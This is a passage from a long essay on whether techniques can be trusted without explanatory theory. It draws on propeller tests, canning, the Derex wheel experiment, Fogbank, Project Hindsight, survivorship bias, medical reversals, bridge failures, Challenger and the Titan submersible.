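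The formula for thrust doesn't work when the aircraft is standing still, because V is zero and C has no meaning. Lesley therefore measured the standing thrust of 67 models separately in 1918. The formula also leaves out the speed of sound. In a 40-mile-an-hour wind with V/ND at 0.66, the tips of Durand's models moved at about 280 feet a second. The tips of a ten-foot propeller turning 2,000 times a minute move at about 1,050 feet a second, close to the speed of sound, where efficiency falls sharply. V/ND can be the same in both cases, so the charts would not show this drop in efficiency.

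Durand and Lesley also checked their data against other evidence. In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, they compared their measurements with calculations that treated each section of the blade as a wing, and in 1926 they compared models with similar full-size propellers in flight. Researchers also used the measurements to look for the mechanism. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* reports a straight-line relation between the speed of a propeller's tips and the speed of the air behind it, within the range of ordinary flight.

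Engineers still needed such tests when they had a theory. In the late 1940s Vincenti tested triangular wings at one and a half times the speed of sound. A new theory predicted that moving a wing's thickest part forward would greatly reduce its drag. He built one wing with its thickest part 20 per cent of the way back and another with it halfway back, and the first had more drag. The theory ignored friction. His team coated the wings with glycerin and found, from where it dried, that air flowed smoothly over about a quarter of the first wing and three-quarters of the second. Smooth flow causes less friction, so moving the thickest part forward had increased friction while reducing the kind of drag the theory covered.

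### Mokyr's epistemic base

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr separates prescriptive knowledge, or instructions for doing things, from propositional knowledge, or beliefs about how the world is. Propositional knowledge includes science as well as any regularity that people have noticed. Mokyr calls the propositional knowledge that supports a technique its epistemic base. When the base is narrowest, people know only that the technique works. He argues that techniques with a narrow base tend to stop improving sooner, because people cannot tell which changes are worth trying.

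The history of canned food supports his argument. In 1810 the French confectioner Nicolas Appert published a method of preserving food by sealing it in glass and boiling it. Nobody knew that bacteria caused spoilage, and the chemist Joseph Gay-Lussac credited the method to the removal of oxygen. That theory gave canners no particular reason to worry about the size of the container. But the heat has to reach the middle, and in solid food the time this takes grows with the square of the width, so a can twice as wide needs about four times as long. In the early 1850s the Royal Navy found that large amounts of its canned meat had rotted, probably in part because the middles of big cans were undercooked.

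Canners learned by trial to cook at higher temperatures, but batches kept spoiling for no reason they could find. In the 1890s, Samuel Prescott and William Underwood at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found heat-resistant bacteria in spoiled cans and measured how slowly the centres of cans warmed up. Canners could then work out cooking times for a new size of can before selling it. Louis Pasteur had shown by the 1860s that microbes spoil food, so the industry took about thirty years to make proper use of that knowledge.

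Sugar beet is a counterexample to his view. Around 1800 the best beets were about 6 per cent sugar, and by 1900 good ones were around 16 per cent. Breeders achieved this without a correct theory of inheritance, since biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's work until 1900. The breeders saved seed from the sweetest roots, and in the 1850s Louis de Vilmorin improved the method by measuring the density of each root's juice and judging parent plants by their offspring.

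Mokyr could answer that breeders had propositional knowledge because they knew that offspring resemble their parents. But if so little is enough, it is hard to find any technique that improved on a narrow base of knowledge, and the claim becomes harder to test. Measurement may better explain the difference between the two cases. A breeder could measure a root's sweetness the same day, whereas a canner might not learn for months that a can had gone bad. Quick, reliable figures can partly substitute for a theory, as those in *Lean's Engine Reporter* did for Cornish engines.

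### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it any better. They used a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of its four spokes held a weight at one of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, but moving the top and right weights outward gives it a better start, so the best wheel balances these two effects.

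Seventy French students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that they would be equally fast.

| | First student | Fifth student |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt (metres an hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
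| Average score on the test of understanding (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fifth student's wheel took about 25 seconds instead of 29. The maximum possible speed was about 154 metres an hour, so the chains achieved roughly 70 per cent of the possible improvement. The students' understanding hardly changed, and their scores were not far above the 3.3 expected from random guessing.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. Their wheels improved about as fast as those in the chains without theories. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both the spin and the balance of the wheel. Students who were told to keep the weights near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced one could do. These students did better than those without a theory on questions about spin, but worse on questions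 about balance.

François Osiurak and colleagues disagreed, and in 2021 they published a partial replication in which understanding rose along with speed. They argue that technology improves partly through technical reasoning, the ability to work out what physical objects will do. Derex and colleagues' results allow for this. Their students favoured arrangements that gave the wheel a good start rather than placing the weights at random, which suggests an intuitive understanding of the problem that the test may have missed.

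Two conflicting experiments with student volunteers and one wheel cannot settle how people developed bows and boats over centuries. Evidence from working craftsmen falls between the two results. Jacob Harris and colleagues interviewed Hadza bow makers in Tanzania and found that they understood some trade-offs in their bows but not others. Derex's result is most convincing for devices like his wheel, which had few adjustable parts and gave each participant an exact score within half a minute.

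### Copying the TEA laser

Derex's students could see the previous arrangement exactly, but real technologies are harder to copy. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Although the design was in print, Collins found that no laboratory had built a working laser from written sources alone. The ones that succeeded had all been in touch with people who had built one, and some failed even with that help.

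Rivalry was part of the reason, because some scientists answered only the questions they were asked. But they could not have passed on everything even if they had wanted to. For example, some of the electrical leads had to be short. A circuit diagram shows which parts the leads connect but not how long they are, so someone working from the diagram could easily make them too long. Someone who copied the layout of a working laser could get short leads without knowing that the length mattered.

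### Fogbank

The United States had to relearn how to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that it had produced for nuclear warheads in the 1980s. It later closed the plant, then needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76 warhead. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of how the material was made, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The difficulties delayed the refurbishment programme by about a year and cost roughly $69 million.

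Los Alamos National Laboratory published its own account the same year. Workers had recreated the old process as closely as they could, but the product still had problems. Investigators eventually traced the trouble to a starting material, from which modern purification removed an impurity that had been essential in the 1980s. Better records would have saved time, but they could not have identified the impurity as essential, because the original makers never knew they depended on it.

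Some lost skills may never have been as special as people think. Polanyi thought it pathetic that scientists with modern instruments could not reproduce a violin by Stradivari. In studies published in 2012 and 2014, Claudia Fritz and colleagues had professional violinists compare old and new violins without knowing which were which. The players generally preferred the new ones.

### How far know-how can be trusted

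Someone who has made a thing reliably for years will probably succeed again with the same materials and equipment. But it is hard to know what has to stay the same, and nobody expected a purer ingredient to spoil Fogbank. Small changes are reasonable if the maker can measure the effect of each one and reverse it if the effect is bad. A design's success in ordinary conditions is much weaker evidence that it will work in new ones, as designers learned with propellers near the speed of sound and, with worse consequences, with bridges.

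Know-how is also a poor guide when something goes wrong. Suppose a process has 20 steps and the product starts to fail. If one step has changed, there are 20 places to look, and if the fault comes from two changes together, there are 190 pairs to check. Someone who knows the mechanism can rule out most of these. Without that knowledge, an engineer can restore every step to the way it was or compare the failed product with one that still works, but both methods need a working version, which may not exist after a plant has closed.

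Written instructions don't help a newcomer much if the author doesn't know which details matter. The laboratories Collins studied did better by visiting people who had a working laser. So an organisation that wants to preserve a technique it can't explain is safer if it keeps using the technique and has new staff work beside experienced ones than if it stops and relies on its files.

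## How the famous examples were selected

Steam engines, aspirin and ether are famous because they worked, and general histories have much less about the unexplained practices that people tried and gave up. People who argue from precedent also tend to confuse how often people build something before anyone can explain it with how often an unexplained practice works. Even if practice always came before theory, nine in ten unexplained practices could still fail.

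### LeCun's other examples

LeCun listed the steam engine, the telescope, the aeroplane, radio and data communication, and the computer as technologies that came before the theory explaining them. The builders of the steam engine did at least have a theory of air pressure.

He was nearly right about the telescope. Craftsmen had made spectacles since the late thirteenth century, and in 1608 the Dutch spectacle maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on a tube with lenses that made distant things look closer. Lipperhey did not arrive at it through theory. But scholars had studied light and vision for centuries, and in 1604 Johannes Kepler had explained how the eye forms an image and why spectacles help. In 1611, only three years after Lipperhey's application, Kepler published a theory of the telescope and used it to propose a better design.

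Gilbert was wrong to treat the telescope as a case where theory had always worked at any size. Stronger telescopes surrounded bright objects with coloured fringes. Astronomers reduced the fringes by making telescopes extremely long, and in the 1670s Johannes Hevelius built one that was about 150 feet long. In 1672 Newton explained the fringes by showing that glass bends each colour by a different amount, but he wrongly concluded that no combination of lenses could remove them. In 1758 John Dollond patented a combination that largely did.

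The aeroplane is LeCun's best example. When the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, nobody had a satisfactory theory of how a wing produces lift. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski worked out the basis of one between 1902 and 1906, and Ludwig Prandtl extended it to real wings during the First World War. The Wrights used an empirical rule instead:

L = k S V² C

L is the lift in pounds, S the area of the wing in square feet, V the airspeed in miles per hour, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant k converts speed into pressure. The Wrights used the accepted value of 0.005 for k, which engineers attributed to John Smeaton, who had improved Newcomen's engine. They took C from measurements by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal.

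The Wrights' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. From their own flights they estimated that k was nearer 0.0033, so a wing that should have lifted 300 pounds would lift only 198, which explained part of the shortfall. They then built a six-foot wind tunnel and tested as many as 200 miniature wings on a balance that measured C without needing k. They found that long, narrow wings lifted better than short, broad ones of the same area. Their 1902 glider used these results and flew well. The Wrights could not explain what causes lift, but they checked and corrected their empirical rule for calculating it before they added an engine.

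LeCun's two remaining examples depend on which theory he means. Radio did come before information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. One of Shannon's results gives the highest rate C, in bits per second, at which a noisy channel can carry messages with almost no errors:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the range of frequencies available, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can carry about 30,000 bits a second. An engineer can build a radio without knowing this limit, just as Watt built engines without knowing Carnot's. But the engineer needs to know that radio waves exist, and that knowledge came from theory. James Clerk Maxwell predicted electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, Heinrich Hertz produced and detected them in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi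 began turning them into a telegraph in about 1895.

Physicists expected radio waves to travel in nearly straight lines and so to miss receivers far beyond the horizon. In 1901 Marconi reported receiving a signal in Newfoundland that had been sent from Cornwall. Some historians doubt that he heard it, but he was soon sending messages across the Atlantic. In 1902 Heaviside and Arthur Kennelly separately suggested the explanation, a layer high in the atmosphere that conducts electricity and sends the waves back down.

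Some of the theory of computing came before computers, and some came after. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out any computation if given the right instructions. The first electronic computer to run a program stored in its own memory did so in Manchester in 1948. Historians disagree about how much Turing's paper influenced the engineers, and Konrad Zuse apparently didn't know of the paper when he built a programmable computer in Berlin in 1941. Universities began to teach computer science as a separate subject only after computers existed, and most of the theory of how many steps a problem requires came later still.

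### Technologies that theory suggested

Other inventions came from theory more directly. In 1917 Albert Einstein worked out that light of the right colour can make an energised atom give off more light of exactly the same kind. Charles Townes and his students used the effect to amplify microwaves in 1954, and in 1958 he and Arthur Schawlow published a proposal for doing the same with visible light. Theodore Maiman built the first laser two years later. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before he knew of any element that could sustain one, and the first reactor ran in 1942. A craftsman working by trial and error would probably not have arrived at either device.

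Both stories also include surprises. In 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were astonished to discover by experiment that uranium atoms can split. Fermi had probably split uranium four years earlier without realising it, because he expected to find heavier elements. Maiman made his laser from a kind of ruby that Schawlow had told a conference would not work.

Practice sometimes comes before theory and sometimes after it, and a writer can make either order look normal by choosing which examples to include or which theory counts. A fairer method would be to take many technologies and trace where each part of them came from. Researchers tried this in two American studies in the 1960s.

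### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The Defense Department wanted to know whether its research spending was worthwhile. Its teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. They looked for anything new in each system compared with its predecessor and traced it back to research "events", each consisting of a new idea and its first tests. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes 710 events and classes 91 per cent of them as technology rather than science. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, had reported in *Science* in 1967 that only 0.3 per cent were undirected science, meaning research not aimed at a practical need.

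Hindsight also supports LeCun. Much of the useful science was what its report calls a "mop-up" effort, done when engineers were already using something with some success but did not understand in detail how or why it worked. For example, noisy torpedo propellers led to research on cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and designers used the results to make quieter propellers.

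Many scientists objected to Hindsight. Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported that even federal officials who liked Hindsight's method thought the study had no direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general. The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique. About 70 per cent of the events it traced were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge.

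Different time windows explain much of the disagreement. Hindsight counted only research done after 1945, and it found that undirected research could take 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine for basic research aimed at a problem. For a missile designed in 1960, it could therefore count only research from the previous 15 years, which excludes most undirected science. TRACES went back to the 1850s. Its history of ferrites, for instance, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with commercial use in the early 1950s. Non-mission research in TRACES peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation (Zach Pirtle and Jared Moore, IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019), so a window as short as Hindsight's would have cut off the peak.

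The studies also defined research differently. Hindsight counted research as directed if it was clearly part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission, while TRACES classified research by its purpose. A physicist's work on crystals, done out of curiosity but on a Navy programme, could count as directed in Hindsight and non-mission in TRACES. Hindsight also left out whatever a new weapon shared with its predecessor, so Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations didn't count, though according to its report engineers used them far more often than any recent discovery. It also gave every event the same weight. Pirtle and Moore illustrate this flaw with the transistor, which counted no more than a minor improvement.

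Careless counting is a less likely explanation. Two Hindsight teams studied the same torpedo separately, and the team that found more events found about 90 per cent of the other team's events. Their breakdowns of who had paid for the work and who had done it were also nearly the same.

A longer window is not always better. Pirtle and Moore argue that the early research in TRACES may not justify spending on basic research now. Traced back far enough, almost every technology depends on some earlier science, and almost every science depends on some earlier instrument.

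Neither study can show how often theory comes first, because both started from technologies that had succeeded. The *Project Hindsight* report acknowledges that it studied only successes and had no control group. It argues that failures are too hard to define, citing the Navaho missile, which never entered service but produced a great deal of useful technology.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole class by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed. It affects the question of how often unexplained practices work much more than the question of what came first. Suppose that people have tried 1,000 unexplained practices and that 50 of them work. Later generations remember 80 per cent of the successes, because people still use them, but only 2 per cent of the failures:

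| | Tried | Remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Practices that work | 50 | 40 |
| Practices that don't | 950 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 |
| Share that works | 5% | 68% |

A historian who checked all 59 remembered cases without a single mistake would conclude that unexplained practices usually work. More research on those cases would not help, because the error comes from the 931 failures that nobody remembers. In terms of odds (successes divided by failures), the calculation is

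(50/950) × (0.80/0.02) = 40/19

so forgetting has multiplied the true odds by 40. All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If people remembered 8 per cent of the failures instead of 2, there would be 76 of them, and 34 per cent of the remembered practices would work. That uncertainty is itself a problem for the argument from precedent, because its supporters would need the true rate and have only the remembered one.

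### Treatments that doctors gave up

Medicine kept better records of its failures than most crafts. Doctors bled patients for more than two thousand years. In the 1830s the Paris doctor Pierre Louis published counts of 77 pneumonia patients, all of them bled. Of the 41 bled in the first four days, 18 died (44 per cent), compared with 9 of the 36 bled later (25 per cent). Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve, and the groups may have differed in other ways. With no unbled patients, Louis could not show that bleeding killed anyone, but his figures did not support the common belief that early bleeding saved lives. He thought bleeding was much less useful than people believed, though he didn't reject it. Most doctors took decades to give it up.

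Radium tonics were sold for a shorter time. In the 1920s William Bailey sold Radithor, water containing dissolved radium, as a cure for fatigue and many other ailments. Eben Byers, a wealthy American industrialist, began drinking it after an injury and said it made him feel better. He drank about 1,400 bottles. Radium collects in bone, and Byers had lost most of his jaw by the time he died in 1932.

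Egas Moniz, a Portuguese neurologist, won a Nobel Prize for lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. He introduced it in 1935 and soon reported that 7 of his first 20 patients were cured and 7 were better, but he had no comparison group and had followed the patients only briefly. American surgeons went on to operate on roughly 40,000 people, many of whom became apathetic or lost control of their behaviour. The operation declined after the first effective antipsychotic drug arrived in the 1950s.

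Supporters of all three treatments could point to people who seemed better, and they could also say why. They believed that bleeding restored the balance of the body's fluids, radium supplied energy, and lobotomy broke up fixed patterns of thought. These explanations were wrong, but people who used the treatments did not think of them as unexplained. A good comparison or a longer follow-up would have helped patients more than another theory.

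### Medical reversals

Doctors still adopt treatments that later fail in trials. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) covers every original article that one leading medical journal published between 2001 and 2010. It counts a result as a reversal if an established practice proved no better than a lesser treatment. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) is a similar review of randomized trials between 2003 and 2017.

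| | Prasad and colleagues | Herrera-Perez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | One | Three |
| Studies that tested an established practice | 363 | 1,644 |
| Reversals | 146 (40%) | 396 (24%) |

In the earlier review, another 138 studies (38 per cent) confirmed the established practice. The figure often quoted from the later review, 13 per cent, is smaller because it is the share of reversals among all 3,017 trials, including those of new treatments.

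These samples are not random, so they don't show that a quarter or two-fifths of medicine doesn't work. Researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. The later review also counted a practice as established if any guideline recommended it or doctors used it outside trials, even if few did. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* compares seven attempts to list low-value practices and finds shares from 16 to 46 per cent. The lowest share comes from a different kind of sample, 45 highly cited studies that claimed a treatment worked. Later research contradicted 7 of them.

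The reversals also don't show that unexplained treatments fail more often than explained ones. Many of the failed practices had a sensible rationale. Paramedics get tired and press less deeply on the chest during resuscitation, so a machine that keeps pressing to the same depth ought to save more lives. In one trial that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe, 5.8 per cent of patients treated with the machine left hospital alive, compared with 9.9 per cent of those treated by hand. Chance could barely explain that difference, but the trial gave no reason to buy the machine. Reversals are evidence against adopting any treatment without good tests, whether or not someone can explain how it works.

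### When the base rate stops mattering

A defender of an unexplained method can fairly reply that if trials show a drug works, it doesn't matter how many other drugs failed. For example, the fact that radium water was useless is no reason to refuse aspirin during a heart attack.

The reply is right when the evidence is strong. A practice from the imaginary thousand starts with odds of 1 to 19 that it works. If it passes a trial that 90 per cent of working practices pass, and that 2.5 per cent of useless ones pass by luck, those odds are multiplied by 0.90/0.025, or 36. They become 36 to 19, a probability of about 65 per cent. A person who started by thinking that half of such practices work would now be 97 per cent sure, so the starting rate still matters a great deal after one ordinary trial. If the practice passes a second, independent trial, the two estimates rise to 98.6 and 99.9 per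 cent. The evidence from ISIS-2, the large trial of aspirin for heart attacks, was so strong that even a very pessimistic starting rate would make no practical difference.

Direct evidence of this kind covers only what the trial tested. Anyone who wants to use the method for something else has to estimate how often such extensions succeed, and that estimate again depends on how the examples were selected. For example, national guidelines recommended compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the leg, although few trials had tested them in stroke patients. In a later, large trial, 10.0 per cent of patients with thigh-length stockings had clots, compared with 10.5 per cent without, and the stockings caused more harm than leaving them off. To predict this, someone would have needed a list of the conditions in which stockings had not helped as well as those in which they had.

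The same is true of any general-purpose method. Suppose a team tries one on 20 tasks and publishes the 5 that went well. Those results may all be sound, but a customer who sees nothing else will expect the method to work on a new task, even though it worked on a quarter of the tasks the team tried.

### Other selected stories

Writers who favour theory select their examples too. Vannevar Bush, who directed American science during the Second World War, said that wartime technology had been possible "only because we had a large backlog of scientific data" (Mills and Mills, 2020), and this idea became central to his plans for science after the war. Radar and the atomic bomb support his claim, but a list of wartime successes leaves out the theories that led to nothing useful. Physicists have understood the basic reactions that power the Sun since the 1930s, but no power station yet sells electricity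 from fusion. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, although chemists design many of them to act on a known target. Encainide and rofecoxib had good theories behind them and were approved, but both were later withdrawn because they were unsafe.

LeCun's account of neglected neural networks has the same weakness. The researchers who dropped the networks for lack of guarantees look foolish because the networks later succeeded. But reviewers in the 1990s also rejected many other methods that lacked guarantees, and few people write about the ones that never succeeded. A funder who backed every neglected method because of this one story would repeat the historian's mistake with the 59 remembered practices.

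By LeCun's account, machines that used his networks were reading more than 10 per cent of American cheques in the late 1990s. This was better evidence than the story of neglect, and a good reason to keep working on neural networks whatever had happened to other unfashionable methods. But it was evidence about reading handwriting, and no one could have concluded from it then that much larger networks would one day write essays.

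## Failures outside the tested range

Engineers extrapolate whenever they build something larger than before, which means they use a method outside the conditions in which people have tested it. One reason this can go wrong, which Galileo explained in *Two New Sciences* in 1638, is that a structure's weight grows faster than its strength when all its dimensions increase in proportion.

### Galileo's beam

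In *Two New Sciences*, Galileo explained why a large structure is weaker than a small one with the same proportions and material. Henry Petroski, an engineer who studied failures, wrote in an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction that the book opens with ships and obelisks that broke after builders scaled them up from smaller ones.

Suppose that a builder doubles the length, width and depth of a beam. Its volume, and so its weight, becomes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as great, but the cross-section that carries the weight becomes only 2 × 2 = 4 times as great. The stress, or force per unit of area, therefore doubles. The same is true of bending. A rectangular beam that rests on supports at its ends has a maximum stress from its own weight of

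σ = 3ρgL²/(4h)

where ρ is the density of the material, g the acceleration due to gravity, L the length and h the depth. Doubling L multiplies the stress by four, and doubling h halves it. If a model beam's own weight uses up a tenth of its strength, an exact copy ten times as large will be at breaking point before it carries any load.

Galileo was wrong about how stress is distributed inside a bent beam, so he overestimated the strength of beams by a factor of about three. His scaling argument still held because he was off by the same factor at every size.

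A builder who has made only small beams can ignore the beams' own weight and still correctly predict how much load they will carry. The builder can't tell from that experience at what size the weight starts to matter.

### Bridges that outgrew their rules

Several famous bridges failed in a similar way. Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker studied 143 structural accidents in a 1977 paper, which the forensic engineer Sean Brady summarises. They concentrated on bridge types that had worked well for years before one collapsed: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, the Quebec in 1907, the Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and several box girder bridges around 1970. In their view, the engineers had provided the strength that accepted methods required, but a factor that was minor in earlier, smaller bridges had become the main one.

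A strut, or bar under compression, shows how this can happen. It can fail by crushing, at a load that does not depend on its length, or by buckling (bowing sideways). The load that buckles a slender strut falls with the square of its length. Suppose a short strut would crush at 100 tonnes and buckle at 300. A designer who knows only about crushing will always predict its failure load correctly. If he doubles the length, the strut will buckle at 75 tonnes, but he will still expect it to hold up to 100.

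Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the Dee at Chester had girders made of cast-iron beams joined end to end and reinforced with wrought-iron ties. Foundries did not usually cast beams longer than about 30 feet, and the Dee's spans of almost 100 feet were the longest of this type. The top edge of a loaded girder is under compression, and if the girder is long and narrow, that edge can bow sideways and twist the whole girder. This had hardly mattered in shorter girders, and the ties made it worse by adding compression. In May 1847 a span collapsed under a train, just after workmen had added gravel to the track bed. Stephenson suggested that the train had come off the rails and struck the girder, but the inquest jury found that the girder was too weak for fast trains. Sibly and Walker blame the twisting, though others have since proposed a fatigue crack.

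The government inspector had disliked the design. In American Scientist (2004), Petroski quotes the engineering historian James Sutherland, who says the inspector "virtually admitted" that he had passed the bridge because so many like it seemed to be working. The inspector was relying on the record of shorter bridges.

The Quebec Bridge was a cantilever bridge, in which long arms reach out from the piers. Its main span of 1,800 feet was only about 5 per cent longer than that of the Forth Bridge in Scotland, but the Forth Bridge was massive, and the Quebec engineers used much less steel. In August 1907 a compression member in the unfinished bridge buckled, and 75 of the 86 workers on it died. The royal commission blamed errors of judgement by the two chief designers, who had underestimated the bridge's weight. It also found that engineers did not know enough about how large steel columns behave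 to design such a bridge economically. Although the span was close to earlier ones, the columns carried more stress than experience with columns built that way could justify.

The Tay Bridge fits this account less well. None of its spans was longer than usual, and the court of inquiry blamed bracing too weak for the gale. The engineer had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have hit the bridge that night. The court's president called the bridge badly designed, built and maintained, so its engineers do not seem to have provided the strength that good practice required. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, assessed 23 major accidents and found that some kind of human error was the main reason for them. The two accounts overlap, since forgetting the limits of a method is a human error, but Blockley's fits the Tay Bridge better.

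### Tacoma Narrows and the limits of a good theory

Leon Moisseiff, who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, was an expert on deflection theory, the most advanced theory of suspension bridges then available. The theory accounts for how the cables change shape under load. It showed that the cables of a long bridge provide much of the resistance to traffic and steady wind, so the deck can be much more flexible than older methods required.

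Leon Moisseiff designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge with a main span 72 times as long as the deck was wide, more than twice the ratio for the George Washington Bridge in New York. Each foot of deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in November 1940, four months after opening, in a wind of 42 miles an hour.

Deflection theory treated the wind as a steady push. But a moving deck changes the flow of air around it, and the air can then push the deck further the way it is already going. A much simplified equation for the twist x of the deck is

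m d²x/dt² + (c − aU) dx/dt + kx = 0

Here m is the deck's inertia, k is its stiffness, c is the damping that makes a swing die away, U is the wind speed, and a is a number that depends on the deck's shape. If U is less than c/a, the deck settles after a disturbance. Above that speed the bracket is negative, and each swing is larger than the last. The calculation for a steady load has only the stiffness term, so it can be perfectly accurate without showing the danger.

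The federal investigators found that the bridge was strong enough for the steady forces that designers normally considered. They blamed oscillations made possible by its exceptional flexibility. They added that engineers had not realised that winds known to have wrecked much lighter bridges could affect one of this size.

Some of that knowledge was old. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied bridges that the wind had destroyed and stiffened his own with trusses and diagonal cables. This stiffening worked so well that later designers forgot the problem and gradually left it out. By the late 1930s several new bridges were moving in the wind, and engineers were adding cables to steady them without agreeing on where the cables should go. Better theory had allowed Moisseiff to build further outside the tested range than a designer with only rules of thumb would have dared.

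### The thirty-year cycle

Sibly and Walker noticed that the failures they studied came about thirty years apart, but offered this as "a point for discussion" rather than a serious finding. Petroski went further, arguing that thirty years is about one professional generation, long enough for engineers to forget why a method has limits.

The intervals are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If the first and last dates were fixed and the other three fell at random, all four intervals would be within three years of their average only about one time in 2,000. But there are about 460 million ways to choose five accidents from 143, so a list that long could contain many regular sequences. Sibly and Walker were not choosing freely, because they wanted well-known failures of established designs. Even so, the Wheeling suspension bridge, in what is now West Virginia, had the longest span in the world when it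 opened in 1849, and the wind destroyed it in 1854. It fits their explanation well but does not fit the cycle, and it is not among their five.

A forecast is a fairer test of the cycle. In 1993 Petroski suggested that a major failure was due around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, a type in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. No completed cable-stayed bridge collapsed. In 2004 he proposed that two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, had fulfilled the prediction instead. Both had closed within days of opening because they swayed. After a bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, he said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that 2007 "might still be in the range". He later ruled that collapse out because the bridge's steel connecting plates had been too thin. Counting failures up to seven years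 early or late would make the forecast cover half of all years, so the cycle has very little support.

The footbridges are better evidence for Sibly and Walker's explanation. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and designers had ignored this because it made no difference to shorter, stiffer bridges. On these two, a small sway made people fall into step to keep their balance, which increased the sway.

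### Challenger

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. On several flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rings or leaked past them. Freezing weather was forecast for *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to stay within the tested range and not launch if the joints were colder than 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight.

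The engineers could also explain why cold might make the seals fail. Pressure opens the joints slightly at ignition, and the rings have to spring back fast enough to fill the gap. In a laboratory test at 75°F, a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact after ten minutes. NASA managers objected that the flight record was inconclusive, because a launch at 75°F had damaged seals too. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and *Challenger* took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

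The engineers' charts described damaged seals but did not compare the temperatures of all the flights. The presidential commission that investigated the accident did. Seven flights had damage, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and taken alone they show no obvious pattern. NASA had recovered the boosters from 16 other flights, whose seals were undamaged:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with seal damage |
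|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

Every undamaged flight had launched at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about one time in 250.

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed the data in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1989. They fitted a curve for the probability p of damage to any one of the six main O-rings in these joints, at temperature T in degrees Fahrenheit:

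p = 1/(1 + e^(−5.085 + 0.1156T))

At 53°F p is 0.26, so the curve predicts damage to between one and two rings. At 31°F p is 0.82, which means about five damaged rings. A standard 90 per cent confidence interval for the number damaged at 31°F runs from about 1.4 to 5.9, so the data are compatible with anything from moderate damage to the near-certain failure of every ring. The interval also assumes that the curve keeps its shape for 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. Curves that predict how well larger neural networks will perform likewise assume that their shape holds beyond the tested range.

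Dalal and his colleagues also used data from ground tests as well as flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13 per cent or more at 31°F and about 2 per cent at 60°F. The exact figures are doubtful, but the uncertainty was no reason to launch, because even the low end of the interval is about as bad as the prediction for the coldest earlier flight.

### Titan

OceanGate, an American company, built the submersible *Titan* to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,840 metres down. Most deep submersibles have a spherical hull of steel or titanium. *Titan*'s hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder five inches thick, with titanium ends. The submersible imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board.

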